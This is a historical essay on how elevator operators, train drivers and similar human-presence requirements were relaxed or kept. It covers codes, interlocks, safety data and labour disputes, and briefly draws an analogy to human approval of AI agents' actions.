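# How Societies Decided to Drop Human-Presence Requirements for Automated Machines

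## What is a human-presence requirement, and what was the person there to do?

A human-presence requirement is a rule that a person must attend a machine while it runs. New York City's building code still requires a "designated competent operator" to be in charge of every passenger or freight elevator that rises more than one story, except "automatic operation elevators". The operator must be at least 18 and must have had instruction in running the equipment safely. Since nearly all elevators are now automatic, the rule applies to very few owners.

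Elevators, metro trains, locomotives, airliners and cars have all needed a person at the controls by law, contract or habit. This person is the operator, whether the job title is elevator operator, motorman, train driver or safety driver in a test car. Over the past century, legislators, regulators, unions and owners relaxed some of these requirements, kept others and brought a few back. A similar choice has now come up for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code, sending messages or spending money. Some of those actions need a person's approval, and somebody has to decide which should continue to need it.

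### Who has the power to drop the requirement

Human-presence requirements come from statutes, technical codes, permit conditions, labor contracts and custom. The source of a requirement determines who must agree to drop it. Safety evidence may persuade an engineering committee but matter little in a wage negotiation.

The elevator rule is part of a technical code, and its drafters made the need for an operator depend on the type of machine. An older version, *Section 27-1005* of the New York City Administrative Code, exempted automatic elevators, sidewalk elevators and "continuous pressure" elevators, which move only while someone holds the button down. An owner who installed automatic equipment could therefore drop the operator without a new vote, though the exemption could spread only as far as devices took over the operator's safety work. Engineers have much of the say over such codes.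 According to Elevator World's *New Requirements for NYC Elevator Systems*, a committee mostly of professional engineers and consultants amends the city's elevator code, a local version of the standard ASME A17.1, and the city council adopts the changes.

A permit condition can depend on a single official or agency. New York City's buildings commissioner can require a competent operator for other devices under the code whenever public safety seems to need one, and can order an owner to remove an incompetent one. A regulator can also keep people at work by withholding approval from a machine. *Automatic Train Control in Rail Rapid Transit* (1976), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, describes a case in Boston, where Massachusetts regulators doubted the safety of new signaling equipment on a branch of the Red Line. From 1971, while they withheld approval, no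 train on the branch could leave a station until a dispatcher radioed that the train ahead had departed.

Boston's subway also had a crew requirement that had outlived its original purpose. Each train carried a motorman and one guard for every two cars, so a four-car rush-hour train had a crew of three. Nobody was sure why the rule existed. The guards may have been there to help passengers out in an emergency, or the rule may have dated from a time when one person could work the doors of only two cars. By 1976 one person could work all the doors on a train of any length, but the union contract still required the larger crews.

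In New York, a contract requires two-person crews on most subway trains, and in 2025 the Transport Workers Union tried to make them a legal requirement too. Most trains carry a driver and a conductor, but some shorter ones have only a driver (Progressive Railroading, *Hochul vetoes two-person crew mandate for NYC subway trains*, 2025). The union feared that the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway, would extend one-person operation. The union's local leaders presented the bill as a safety measure (Streetsblog, *Hochul Will Veto Controversial Bill Mandating Two Operators on Most Subway Trains*, 2025). It passed 144 to 0 in one house and 57 to 2 in the other. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on December 19, 2025, citing a cost of as much as $10 million a year.

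The veto did not change how the trains were crewed. In *New York governor vetoes bill requiring two-person subway crews*, Lassen (2025) quoted the president of the union's local branch, who responded that the contract already bars the MTA from extending one-person operation on its own. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that objects to the cost of two-person crews, also expected them to stay. The union presumably wanted a statute because, unlike the contract, it would not come up for renegotiation. In late November 2026 the union and the MTA had still not settled a new contract. The Chief's *Local 100 contract agreement with MTA rejected by union's executive committee* traced the latest breakdown to penalties for absenteeism.

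Some evidence supported Hochul. New York University researchers found that only 6 percent of more than 400 transit lines around the world used two operators, according to the Marron Institute's *Research on Subway Operators Influences New York Governor*. That makes it hard to argue that subways in general need two people. But the researchers' count didn't compare accident rates, and it gives the union no reason to give up a clause it has already won.

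Custom is the least binding of the five sources. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* recounts that as elevators became automatic, owners kept some operators because they still had essential work and others because riders felt safer with a person in the car. An owner can end a custom without anyone's permission, though riders or tenants may object.

### Where the person can be

The person can be at the controls, on board but not driving, watching remotely, or on call. Metro engineers describe the move away from the controls with a scale called the Grades of Automation (GoA). Britain's rail regulator lists who does each task at each grade in the Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024):

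| Grade | Where the person is | What is left for staff |
|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | At the controls | Driving, watching the track, doors, emergencies |
| GoA2 | At the controls of an automatic train | Watching the track, doors, emergencies |
| GoA3 | On board, not driving | Emergencies, putting the train in and out of service, sometimes the doors |
| GoA4 | No staff needed on board | Emergencies, in part, from a control center |

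A train's grade of automation describes what it can do without staff, which is not always how a metro runs it. Attendants on London's Docklands Light Railway close the doors, so the trains need them. *Metro Automation*, by researchers working with the Community of Metros, found that some other metros put attendants on every train of a GoA4 line for reasons such as customer service. It calls this "Attended GoA4". Counting every GoA4 line as unstaffed therefore overstates how many trains run without staff aboard.

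Unattended operation means running a machine with no staff on board. It usually comes with remote supervision, in which people elsewhere oversee the machine and can stop, advise or take it over. Under the British guidance, passengers in every carriage of an unattended train must be able to speak to a controller, and an emergency alarm must bring the relevant camera picture onto the controller's screen. When remote supervision is not enough, people on call respond. If a train fails, they may go out to it and drive it slowly from an onboard console, or fetch it with a recovery train. Because they were not watching beforehand, they depend on someone else to notice the trouble, and passengers have to wait for them to arrive.

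The Office of Technology Assessment judged in 1976 that removing everyone, including control-room staff, was probably neither feasible nor desirable. Nearly half a century later, the British regulator still assumes there will be controllers and recovery staff. So far, "driverless" has meant that fewer people work per machine, and they work further away from it.

Two terms from discussions of AI describe how much a machine may do before a person acts. A human is "in the loop" if an action must wait for a person's approval, as Boston's trains waited for the dispatcher's radio message. A human is "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while a person, such as a metro controller, watches and can intervene. One railway can use both arrangements. Under the British guidance, an unattended train leaves a station without anyone's approval, but if its obstacle detector stops it, it should stay stopped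 until an authorized person has recorded the suspected cause, how staff resolved it, and that it is safe to continue.

### The six jobs

These requirements seldom specified what the person was there to do. Job descriptions, crew agreements and safety guidance together suggest six duties.

1. Moving the machine. The U.S. Office of Personnel Management's *Federal Wage System Job Grading Standard for Elevator Operating, 5438* (1969) describes an operator who starts and stops the car with hand controls, sets its direction and brings it level with the floor.
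2. Guarding the doors or the path ahead. The same elevator operator opened and closed doors and gates by hand. On Chicago lines without signals, train drivers kept their distance from the train in front by eye.
3. Handling faults. Elevator operators told a supervisor about doors that did not close properly. On the Lindenwold Line between Philadelphia and New Jersey, the operator helped finish the trip on time if the automatic driving equipment failed.
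4. Evacuating people. Boston's guards may have owed their jobs to this. A British railway without staff on board must have a plan, with timings, for getting passengers to safety from any part of the line.
5. Deterring crime and reassuring riders. Operators in public buildings reported visitors' improper conduct, and their presence gave nervous riders some confidence in the machine.
6. Carrying responsibility. New York's elevator rule puts the car in the operator's "charge", which is a wider duty than working the controls. If something goes wrong, there is a named person to question, retrain or remove.

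Engineers have long had good substitutes for much of the guarding. An interlock is a device that makes an unsafe combination impossible, such as an elevator moving while a landing door is open. On unattended trains in Britain, an interlock must prevent both the automatic system and any person from starting the train if a door is obstructed and not proved locked. A fail-safe design puts the machine into a safe state, usually a stop, when a fault occurs. A train that cannot confirm that it is safe to move stays where it is, and after a set time the railway treats it as failed and sends for recovery. Some fail-safe devices protect against operator failure, such as the "deadman" control in a driver's cab, which keeps the train from running if the driver collapses or stops paying attention.

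People were not especially good at this job. Chicago's trains had 35 collisions with injuries between 1964 and 1974, and the Office of Technology Assessment listed operator error among the causes of every one. On much of that network, only the driver's eyesight kept trains apart, so almost any collision there would count as the driver's mistake. Even so, a person alone seems to have been a weak safeguard, and the Office concluded that automatic protection prevented collisions and derailments better than manual methods did.

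The Office reported a belief that passengers felt safer with an operator on board, both for help in an emergency and for protection against attack. Yet it found no sign that cutting the crew to one person had exposed passengers to more crime. Those trains still had one employee, so the finding is little evidence about trains with none. Simple objects can provide some of this protection. New York City, for example, requires a mirror in some elevators, placed so that a person about to step in can see whether anyone is already inside.

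Automating one of the six jobs can also make the person worse at the others. The Office found that drivers came to take automatic protection for granted and forgot what to do when it was out of order, and that accidents tended to happen at those times. In August 1975 a Boston train running by sight entered a tunnel and hit a train that was waiting at a defective signal device. About two minutes later a third train, also running by sight, hit the second. People who supervise a machine also tend to accept its output without enough checking, a related weakness called automation bias. The Lindenwold Line made every operator drive one trip a day by hand, which kept up the skill needed for faults and slippery rails. The San Francisco area's BART system had made less use of its operators. To take over, they had to stop the train and then run it at reduced speed, which also delayed the trains behind.

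A railway or company that wants to remove the operator usually has to persuade someone that the machine and the remaining staff will cover this work. It can do this with a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under a common test, the equivalence principle, the new system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable one that regulators have already accepted. Fewer collisions might therefore make up for slower evacuations. The Office of Rail and Road is stricter. It expects the whole system to do at least as well as one with drivers and signallers, and each human function to be performed at least as well by the technical system that replaces it. An evacuation plan, for example, must be at least as effective as having staff on the train.

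The regulator also asks railways to find substitutes for what a driver does just by being there, such as noticing damaged track or severe weather, or responding to how passengers behave. These are probably the hardest parts of the job to replace with confidence, because few job descriptions mention them and a railway may learn of one only after the driver has gone.

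## What replaced the elevator operator's safety work?

Engineers took more than sixty years to automate what elevator operators did by hand. Push-button control dates from 1886, and fully automatic control of groups of elevators dates from about 1962. For much of that time, a large building could have a mostly automatic elevator and still employ an operator to ride in it.

| Operator's task | What took it over | When |
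|---|---|---|
| Starting, steering and stopping the car | Push buttons and a floor controller | 1886 to 1901 |
| Keeping the car still while a door is open, and the door locked while the car is away | Electric contacts and interlocks | 1890s onward |
| Bringing the car level with the floor | Micro-leveling | Early 1920s |
| Choosing which calls to answer | Collective control | 1925 |
| Opening and closing the doors | Powered doors | 1920s to 1948 |
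| Spacing out the cars in a busy building | Automatic dispatching | 1925 to 1962 |

### Buttons in place of a rope

Operators of hydraulic elevators used to pull a rope that opened and closed a valve. In 1886 the Boston engineer John H. Clark patented a replacement with two electric buttons, one for up and one for down, according to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series by the historian Lee Gray. The rider had to hold the button down for the whole trip and release it at the right floor, so stopping accurately still took some skill. Andrew Coyle's 1891 design had a button for each floor, which the rider pressed once, and a call button at every landing.

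The call buttons let a person on another floor send for the car while somebody was riding in it, a conflict an operator would have resolved. Coyle put a switch under the car floor so that a rider's weight disabled the landing buttons. This was safe, but only one passenger or group could use the elevator at a time.

The Otis engineer John D. Ihlder applied for patents on a more practical system in 1897. Its main part was the floor controller, a drum turned in step with the car by a chain from the motor. A metal strip with a gap spiraled around the drum, and each floor button had its own contact pressing on the strip. As the car reached the chosen floor, the gap reached that floor's contact and the motor stopped. The controller also slowed the car beforehand, since a heavy load would otherwise carry it past the landing. If anyone opened a shaft door or the car door, the circuit broke and the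 car could not move.

Elevator World also describes an early attempt to check whether the public could use such a machine safely. In 1902 the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that gave awards for inventions, sent a committee to examine an Otis elevator designed for private houses. The committee interviewed Ihlder and then tried every combination of actions its members thought likely in practice. They observed that a designer can leave much to an attendant's discretion but must make an elevator for unskilled riders handle each mistake automatically. The committee was impressed and recommended a medal, although it had tested only one working elevator and had no record of how such elevators performed after years of use.

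### Eight steps for one ride

A ride in an early push-button elevator took eight steps, by Gray's count. The passenger (1) pressed a button in the hall to call the car, (2) opened the shaft and car doors, (3) stepped in, (4) closed the doors and (5) pressed the button for a floor. On arrival, the passenger (6) opened the doors, (7) stepped out and (8) closed them.

Half of these steps were door work that an operator would otherwise have done. The electric contacts could detect an open door but could not close it. If a passenger left without doing step 8, the car stayed where it was and nobody else could use it. Cyprien Mailloux, an electrical engineer, had planned for this in an 1895 patent. Each landing was to have a notice that the elevator would not work unless all the landing doors were closed, and a row of arrows showing where the car had stopped with a door open. If an arrow stayed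 down too long, a waiting passenger could sound an alarm at the landing it indicated.

This was tolerable in a private house or small apartment building, but it would not have worked in an office tower, where many people wanted the elevator at once. The early machines also had to run fairly slowly to stop level with the floor.

### Leveling, calls and dispatching

Micro-leveling solved the stopping problem in the early 1920s. In one Otis design the main motor cut out as the car approached a landing, and a smaller motor brought it level. Fast elevators also needed a better way to track the car's position, since their ropes could slip or stretch. Otis attached steel tapes to the car itself to drive the machine that selected the floors.

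Three Otis engineers, David Lindquist, Edward Dunn and David Larson, then worked on serving several people at once. They applied for a group of patents in 1925, and their system became known as collective control. Passengers at the landings pressed "up" or "down", and the system stored the calls. On its way up, the car stopped for everyone who wanted to go up, then it reversed and collected the people going down. If a passenger had called the car and walked away, it waited a few seconds and moved on.

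The team designed versions with and without an operator. In the version for large buildings, the car selected its stops automatically, while the operator pressed floor buttons for the passengers, worked the doors and started the car. The operator also had switches to skip floors when the car was full, run on the second motor if the main one failed, and move with the doors open in a fire. Elevator World takes this crowded panel as a sign that the inventors were reluctant to remove the operator completely. A simpler compromise, called dual control, let a building employ an operator during rush hours and run the elevator automatically the rest of the day.

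Large buildings also had to coordinate their elevators. Four to eight cars might serve the same floor, leaving the top and bottom in rotation at regular intervals. The operatorless Otis design of May 1925 could coordinate cars in a simple way. One car handled light traffic, others joined as demand grew, and only one car answered each call. Nichols's *The Evolution of Elevators* dates full automatic control and supervision to 1962.

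### Doors

Operating the doors was the last of the operator's routine tasks inside the car to be automated. Most American buildings still had manually controlled doors in the early 1920s, according to Elevator World's *The M-C-K Automatic Safety*. By the middle of the decade, Otis could supply powered doors that began to open when the car was still a few inches from the landing. These were for cars with operators, who closed the doors with a lever once passengers had got in or out. Passengers who ran the elevator themselves still had to move the doors by hand.

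Otis did not explain this. Gray suggests that the powered doors of the time may have been too crude to use safely without an operator, which seems likely. An operator can see whether someone is standing in the way before closing a door. An automatic door needs another way to detect the person, such as the sensitive edge or light beam that makes a modern door reverse.

Nichols, who worked for Otis, dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless elevator to 1950, in the Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas. Neither can literally be a first, because Otis had been selling elevators without operators to homeowners for half a century, and New York City's *Article 14. Elevators* (1938) already defined powered doors that opened and closed automatically. Nichols presumably means the first large commercial building to combine all these devices.

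### What the Bureau of Standards found

The best early evidence on elevator safety devices comes from *Results of a Survey of Elevator Interlocks* (Oakes and Dickinson, 1921), by two engineers at the US Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory. The paper combined accident statistics with inspections the Bureau made in 1918 and 1919. The Bureau was helping the American Society of Mechanical Engineers write a national safety code, and the drafters disagreed most about how to protect the doors to the elevator shaft.

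Falling elevators caused few elevator deaths. Coroners in Manhattan recorded 721 elevator deaths from 1907 to 1918. In 292 cases (40.5 percent) the victim fell down the shaft, and in 335 (46.5 percent) the moving car crushed the victim against the sill or frame of the shaft door. Broken cables, falling cars, workmen hit in the shaft and all other causes made up the remaining 13 percent. The pattern was similar in Cook County, Illinois (which includes Chicago), where falling elevators caused 24 of the 401 elevator deaths between 1904 and early 1916.

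Two kinds of device could protect a shaft door. An electric contact kept the car from moving while the door was open, which prevented most crushing accidents. But it did not keep the door shut after the car left, so a person could still open it and step into an empty shaft. Buildings with contacts relied on the ordinary door latch to prevent this. The Bureau checked several hundred latches and found 30 percent of them out of order, mostly through wear, looseness or lack of oil. Some were so badly designed that a door shut quickly would bounce open before the latch caught. The second device, a full interlock, kept the car from moving until the door was locked and kept the door locked until the car came back.

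The inspectors then looked at whether the contacts and interlocks worked. They covered about 850 elevators and found devices at some 4,400 landings.

| Area | Did the law require interlocks? | Landings with a device | Devices not working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Pennsylvania cities and towns | Yes | 513 | 47 (9.2%) |
| New Jersey | Yes | 1,239 | 73 (5.9%) |
| Philadelphia | Yes | 503 | 66 (13.1%) |
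| Uptown New York | No | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Downtown New York | No | 1,926 | 2 (0.1%) |

Maintenance explains much of the variation. The downtown New York devices were in large office buildings with their own elevator crews, while nearly all the uptown buildings had heavy traffic and no regular maintenance. Within New Jersey, where one law covered everyone, 2.2 percent of devices in well-maintained buildings had failed, compared with 15.1 percent in busy buildings without regular maintenance. Oakes and Dickinson expected this last group to contain by far the largest share of elevators in almost any city.

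New York did not require interlocks, and about 64 percent of the downtown landings inspected had none. Owners who bought them voluntarily were probably also more willing to maintain them, so the downtown result is a poor guide to how interlocks would perform everywhere. Some interlocks in Philadelphia, however, had worked for 15 years or more, with repairs costing no more than a dollar per landing over the whole period.

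Enforcement mattered too. In parts of one state, people did not seem to know that the law required interlocks, and many owners installed them only after receiving a letter from an insurance inspector. In another state, every elevator the Bureau examined had the required interlock.

People also switched the protection off. Elevators with interlocks needed an emergency switch so that the car could still run in a fire or if a contact failed. In a separate check of 43 uptown elevators, inspectors found that only 44.6 percent of the 504 landings had working protection. At 29.4 percent, somebody had left the emergency switch on although the equipment worked. At the other 26 percent, the system had broken down and somebody had bypassed or disconnected it. The devices were cheap, which may explain many of the breakdowns, but not the switches left on when nothing was broken. The inspectors also checked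 22 uptown cars with contacts on the car gate, and on seven of them somebody had tied up or plugged the contact so that the car would run with the gate open.

Oakes and Dickinson wanted to fix the emergency switch by redesigning it, not by training operators better. The new switch would work only while a person held it in the emergency position, and it would be hard to jam there. They also wanted contacts to be fail-safe. According to Elevator World's *Emergency Access to Elevator Shafts*, the national code of 1921 put the emergency release behind glass that the operator had to break. An early edition of the code, quoted by GlobalSpec, also warned designers to allow for wear and rough use of door locks and contacts.

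### How many deaths could interlocks prevent?

The abstract of the 1921 paper estimates that good interlocks might prevent 73.8 percent of all fatal accidents. The body applies this figure only to deaths among the public, and gives 54 percent for employees in industrial buildings.

The higher figure matches one set of data, newspaper reports from January 1913 to July 1918. Of the 407 deaths among the public in these reports, about 300 happened at the shaft door, half from falls and half from crushing. Counting employees and the other people who died lowers the share at the door to roughly 60 percent. In Manhattan it was 87 percent. The newspapers may have covered some kinds of accident more than others, so the exact number deserves little weight. But every large set of deaths in the paper points to the door as a major hazard.

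These percentages are also closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because they count every death at the door as preventable. That assumes the interlock works and nobody has switched it off, but the Bureau's own inspections often found interlocks that were broken or disabled.

Philadelphia offers some evidence of what interlocks did. The city required them on passenger elevators, and in 1918 four people died on those elevators, one passenger and three operators or mechanics. Another 19 people died on the city's freight elevators and hoists, which were not required to have interlocks. Oakes and Dickinson called this a remarkable result, but freight elevators were also dangerous in other ways. Many were open platforms whose design had hardly changed since 1870, according to Elevator World's *Elevator Accidents 1870-1920*. Comparing passenger elevators before and after the law would have been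 more convincing.

### Were elevators safer without operators?

The 1921 paper cannot show what replaced the operator's safety work, because it never compares elevators with and without operators. Its death counts, which include some operators, combine passenger and freight elevators and don't record whether a trained person was at the controls.

The figures suggest that operators did not guard the doors reliably. Manhattan's 1911 regulations made them responsible for the shaft doors, which had to be bolted so that only the operator could open them, and closed before the car moved. Hundreds of people still died at those doors around that time, though some of these deaths must have been on freight elevators without a trained operator. Oakes and Dickinson found that operators in busy buildings without maintenance crews rarely received definite instructions. Some cities required operators to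 pass an examination for a license, but they had waived this rule in certain cases during the war and had not yet resumed strict enforcement.

Most interlocks in this period were probably added to elevators that still had operators. The lives they saved are a reason to install interlocks, with or without an operator. They are a weaker reason to remove the operator, because they show only that a maintained device could do the most important part of the guarding at least as well as the operator did.

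In a 1953 patent application, an inventor named Lerch called automatic elevators "substantially safer" than manual ones because door operation and leveling no longer depended on human judgment. The passage, quoted in Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design*, is weak evidence because it contains no figures and Lerch was trying to patent a signal for automatic elevators.

Elevator deaths have fallen over the long run. Manhattan alone averaged 60 a year from 1907 to 1918. Live Science's *Despite Fatal NYC Accident, Elevators Still Safer than Stairs* puts the modern total at 27 a year for the whole United States, which has far more elevators than Manhattan did then. Removing operators is therefore unlikely to have caused a large and lasting rise in deaths. The decline doesn't show that removing them helped, since interlocks, brakes, doors and inspections all improved over the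 same century. Separating the effects would require comparing deaths per trip in similar buildings with the same door protection, some with operators and some without.

### How the operator rule lost its force

New York City kept its operator rule and widened the exceptions. Under the 1911 regulations, every elevator in Manhattan needed an operator with at least a month's experience, unless it was a fully automatic push-button elevator in a one-family house. From March 1916, the city's code exempted fully automatic push-button passenger elevators in any building. Other local codes use nearly the same wording for this exemption.

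The 1916 exception depended only on the type of machine. An automatic elevator still needed a certificate before use and a city inspection every three months, but so did passenger elevators with operators. New York did not make interlocks a condition either, since it had no interlock requirement at the time of the Bureau's survey.

This was nine years before Otis applied for its collective-control patents, so the law was ahead of the technology. Riders' reluctance and the 1945 operators' strike probably influenced when owners dropped their operators more than the code did.

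In 1938 the city defined the exception more precisely. "Automatic operation" meant that a momentary press of a button, in the car or at a landing, made the car start and then stop at the right floor. These elevators needed no operator. Continuous-pressure elevators were exempt too, presumably because they stopped as soon as the rider let go of the button. The city put "signal operation" in a separate category. These elevators also stopped at the right floor automatically, but someone in the car had to press a switch to start them, so they still needed an operator.

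Another early set of rules, *Section 38 Elevators*, based its operator requirements on speed. Elevators that traveled faster than 100 feet a minute required a competent operator aged 18 or over, while the minimum age for slower ones was 16. A speed test makes sense if the main worry is whether the operator can stop the car accurately, but it would have become outdated once micro-leveling took over that task.

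The national code also allowed for automatic elevators from its first edition in 1921. It required an electric contact on every passenger car's door or gate but let "button-control" elevators run with the gate open if nobody was inside, according to Elevator World's *The American Safety Code for Elevators and Escalators, Part 3*. Although this exception concerned gates, it shows that the drafters expected some cars to travel empty, with no operator to close the gate.

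The 1925 edition added advice on when each rule should apply to existing elevators. Some rules were to apply immediately, others up to two years after adoption, and some only to new installations. The drafters thought it would be impractical to apply any of the rules retroactively in older cities, where many elevators were old. In those cities, new safety standards would take effect mainly as owners replaced their equipment.

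Some later rules covered small judgments that elevator operators used to make. A rule published by the California Department of Industrial Relations requires an automatic elevator that has just delivered a passenger to wait at least five seconds before a call from another floor can move it, unless the car door contact or the emergency stop switch has operated in the meantime. The wait gives the passenger time to open the door and get out.

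The operator's role in fires was harder to replace with a device. New York City's *Article 1*, from a later version of its code, required buildings at least 75 feet high to keep an elevator ready for the fire department day and night, with a person available who could run it. Buildings of up to 150 feet did not need this person if their elevators were automatic or continuous-pressure and had special key switches that gave firefighters sole control. Taller buildings still needed someone available, even if every elevator was automatic.

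## Why did riders and owners take so long to accept elevators without operators?

Push-button elevators were carrying people in private houses by the end of the 1890s, but most office buildings did not use them until the 1950s and 1960s. For most of the intervening years, automatic elevators could not cope with a busy office building. Once they could, New York lost most of its operators in little more than a decade. Some riders were certainly afraid, but popular accounts attribute too much of the delay to fear. In a story for NPR, for example, Henn (2015) dates the driverless elevator to 1900 and says that people hated it and that the public took more than 50 years to become comfortable with it.

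### Office traffic

Some of Otis's 1925 designs for busier buildings still kept the operator. Gray describes one for department stores in which the car stopped at every floor automatically, while the operator started it, worked the doors and told shoppers what each floor sold. By 1927 some buildings had largely automatic elevators with operators still aboard, according to an article in the newspaper archive Papers Past.

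Removing the operator created new problems in crowded cars. An operator with a full car could ignore further calls, but a simple automatic car would keep stopping for people who could not get in. Devices that weighed the load already existed, but Charles Lerch, the inventor who had called automatic elevators safer than manual ones, thought them inaccurate and hard to maintain. In 1953 he applied for a patent on a springy floor made of square panels, with switches that measured how much of the floor people were standing on. Riders also got in each other's way at the doors, so Lerch designed a sign that lit up when someone inside was about to get off. According to Elevator World, a 12-story building in San Antonio installed the first of these signs, which flashed the word "OUT".

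Some people in the industry doubted that office elevators could run without operators. Joshua Shirley, an Otis construction supervisor, wrote in a patent application of May 1950 that operatorless elevators were "not practical in office buildings" with heavy traffic. He proposed an early form of remote supervision instead. Each car would have a television camera and a two-way speaker, and operators at a first-floor console would ask passengers where they were going and press the buttons for them. Shirley had an invention to promote, but he had also spent 35 years installing elevators and evidently did not think the problem was solved.

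Otis soon installed an electronically controlled system in an insurance building in Evanston, Illinois, and claimed that it made self-service practical in busy offices for the first time, according to Time's *Goods & Services*. The system favored upward trips in the morning and downward trips at quitting time. It cost only 2.5 percent more to install than elevators with operators, so owners of new buildings had little reason to choose the older kind based on equipment price.

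The number of elevator operators in New York then fell by about 70 percent in 13 years, from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in late 1963, according to figures from the union leader Thomas Shortman in Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963), a reposted news report. That decline seems fast given that elevators can last for decades, and it suggests that riders' reluctance delayed the change in offices by years rather than half a century.

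Some owners kept their operators for reasons unrelated to fear. The San Diego Reader (1976) explained that adding anything new to an old elevator meant modernizing all of it, but an owner who only repaired existing parts could leave it as it was. One downtown hotel ran a manual elevator alongside two automatic ones. The manual elevator's operator insisted, probably correctly, that guests could not manage it without him.

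### Confused riders and talking elevators

Riders were used to telling an operator their floor and waiting. Without an operator, they had to press the right button and keep clear of the doors, and many found this difficult, according to Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*. Elevator historian Lee Gray told Henn that people would step into a car, see no operator, and step back out to look for one.

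Many owners responded by buying automatic elevators and keeping their operators. The New Yorker reported in 1954 that most elevators going into big new office and apartment buildings were designed to be automatic, but that owners would run them with operators until they were convinced that tenants would press their own buttons. This was expensive but cautious, because an owner who removed the operator too soon could bring the operator back. A building may therefore have installed automatic elevators years before people rode them without an operator.

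Manufacturers tried to shorten the wait with recorded voices. In the summer of 1954 Westinghouse introduced its "Phantom Voice" in the new National Distillers Building in New York. A tape player in the machine room sent messages to a loudspeaker in the car, and each message responded to something a rider had or had not done:

- If nobody chose a floor, the recording asked for one.
- If someone held the door, it asked them to let go.
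- If someone pressed the red emergency button, which stopped the car, it explained what had happened and how to pull the button out again.
- If the car stopped because of a fault, it said that a protective device had operated and asked the rider to press the alarm bell to notify the engineer.

Popular Science reported a version in which the rider could talk to an engineer through the car's speaker. In Gray's account for NPR, the recording told riders to use the telephone in an emergency. The alarm and the telephone replaced part of the operator's role in handling faults, since a trapped passenger could use them to reach someone on call elsewhere in the building.

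Otis presented its own system, "Elevoice", at a building owners' convention in June 1955. It stored messages on a magnetic drum that turned once every three seconds. Besides giving instructions, it could announce floors, read out the names of an office building's tenants or list the day's sales in a department store. Otis was therefore also offering to automate the service that its 1925 department store design had left to the operator.

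The voice and the stop button both predated the 1950s systems, which added an explanation at the moment a rider needed it. By 1935, a recording in lifts at the London Underground's Strand station asked passengers to stand clear of the gates, according to Papers Past's *Robot Lifts*. The red stop button, which Henn calls the biggest calming device ever invented, had a precedent in the safety switch that Otis put on the passengers' panel of its operatorless design in 1925.

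There is little evidence for Henn's conclusion that these innovations worked, though they may have. Elevator World's history relies on press reports and advertising, neither of which measured whether riders became calmer or made fewer mistakes. Only one of the ten automatic elevators in the National Distillers Building talked, so Westinghouse could have compared how people behaved in it and in the other nine, but no such comparison seems to have appeared. Several of the messages dealt with delay more than fear, including one that told riders they were holding up the car. The New Yorker expected owners to switch the voices off once tenants had learned what to do.

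### Did the 1945 strike cause the change?

Henn gives a central role to a 1945 strike by New York elevator operators. The strike brought the city to a halt, building owners demanded a change, and the elevator industry set out to win over the public.

The strike began on September 24, 1945, lasted about six days and involved 15,000 workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Work Stoppages Caused by Labor-Management Disputes in 1945* (1946). It was one of only 42 strikes that began in the United States that year and involved 10,000 workers or more. Freeman writes in *Working Class New York* (2021) that over a million and a half people stayed home or milled around the streets, and that mail delivery stopped.

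The figures for the strike's cost are less reliable. Freeman gives an estimated loss to the economy of $100 million and says that federal tax collections fell by $8 million a day. Henn reports $100 million "in lost taxes", apparently confusing the two figures, since six days at $8 million comes to $48 million. Even as an estimate of the loss to the whole economy, $100 million is rough. The Bureau declined to estimate the total effect of the year's strikes because it could not measure their secondary effects, and nearly all the damage from this strike was secondary. On the fifth day, Mayor La Guardia said only that the strike had cost employers and workers millions of dollars, according to the Timaru Herald's *Lift Workers' Strike* (1945).

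The Bureau recorded the cause of the strike as an unsatisfactory War Labor Board decision on wages and hours. Automation was not the issue. Freeman describes a long dispute over whether owners would accept recommendations from a Board panel. Governor Thomas Dewey pressed both sides to accept an arbitrator, who gave the strikers favorable terms.

Automatic elevators would have only partly protected the owners from the strike. The strikers included doormen, porters, firemen and maintenance workers as well as elevator operators. A quarter of a million garment workers stayed out because they would not cross a picket line, and presumably they would have stayed out even if the elevators had been running. Parziale (2021), in a thesis on this strike and a dock strike that followed, argues that such solidarity was a large part of the workers' power.

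The timing also fits Henn's account poorly. Owners had been through elevator strikes before 1945. In Thomas's *Oral History Interview with Albert E. Perry* (1977), a union organizer recalled a garment district strike in 1934 and a citywide apartment house strike in 1936 that lasted two to three weeks. The Dominion's *Skyscraper Liftmen on Strike* (1943) reported a strike that year in the 12 buildings of Radio City, where 27,000 people worked. None of these strikes led to a general conversion. Five years after the 1945 strike, New York still had its 35,000 operators. Time listed the Empire State Building among the skyscrapers tied up in 1945, yet its managers did not plan to start installing automatic elevators until December 1963.

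The 1945 strike still plausibly mattered more than the earlier ones. Perry recalled that in 1934, with so many people out of work, owners could easily find replacements to run the elevators. According to Freeman, they could not do so in 1945 because the strikers were too militant. When an insurance company tried it in its building, a 20-year-old operator named Evelyn Wensel slapped and punched her replacement. Owners who could no longer replace operators with other people had more reason to want automatic elevators, and the settlement added to it by making operators more expensive.

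The strike therefore probably strengthened a motive that owners already had. It does not explain the timing of the change, which fits better with the arrival of automatic elevators that could handle office traffic. Comparing orders for automatic elevators before and after September 1945, in New York and in cities without a big strike, would test the strike's effect much better than most accounts do.

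### Crime, tenants and the union

By 1963 some riders worried more about who else might be in the elevator than about the machine. The news report with Shortman's figures described young women who refused to board an empty car and waited until perhaps half a dozen people were inside. It also noted that no police figures showed an increase in crime since automatic elevators had become popular. This is weak reassurance, because the report does not say whether the police counted crimes in elevators separately. Some newer buildings had put television cameras in their elevators, with screens in the lobby. One doorman on East 61st Street said he had spotted a stranger that way and thrown him out.

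It is unclear how hard the operators' union fought for a law to keep operators on automatic elevators. No legislature appears to have passed one. In New York, such a law would have reversed an exemption dating from 1916. In 1952, operators in Philadelphia told a reporter it would be many years before automatic elevators replaced them. By 1963, Shortman was predicting that the elevator man would be "a thing of the past" in New York within a decade.

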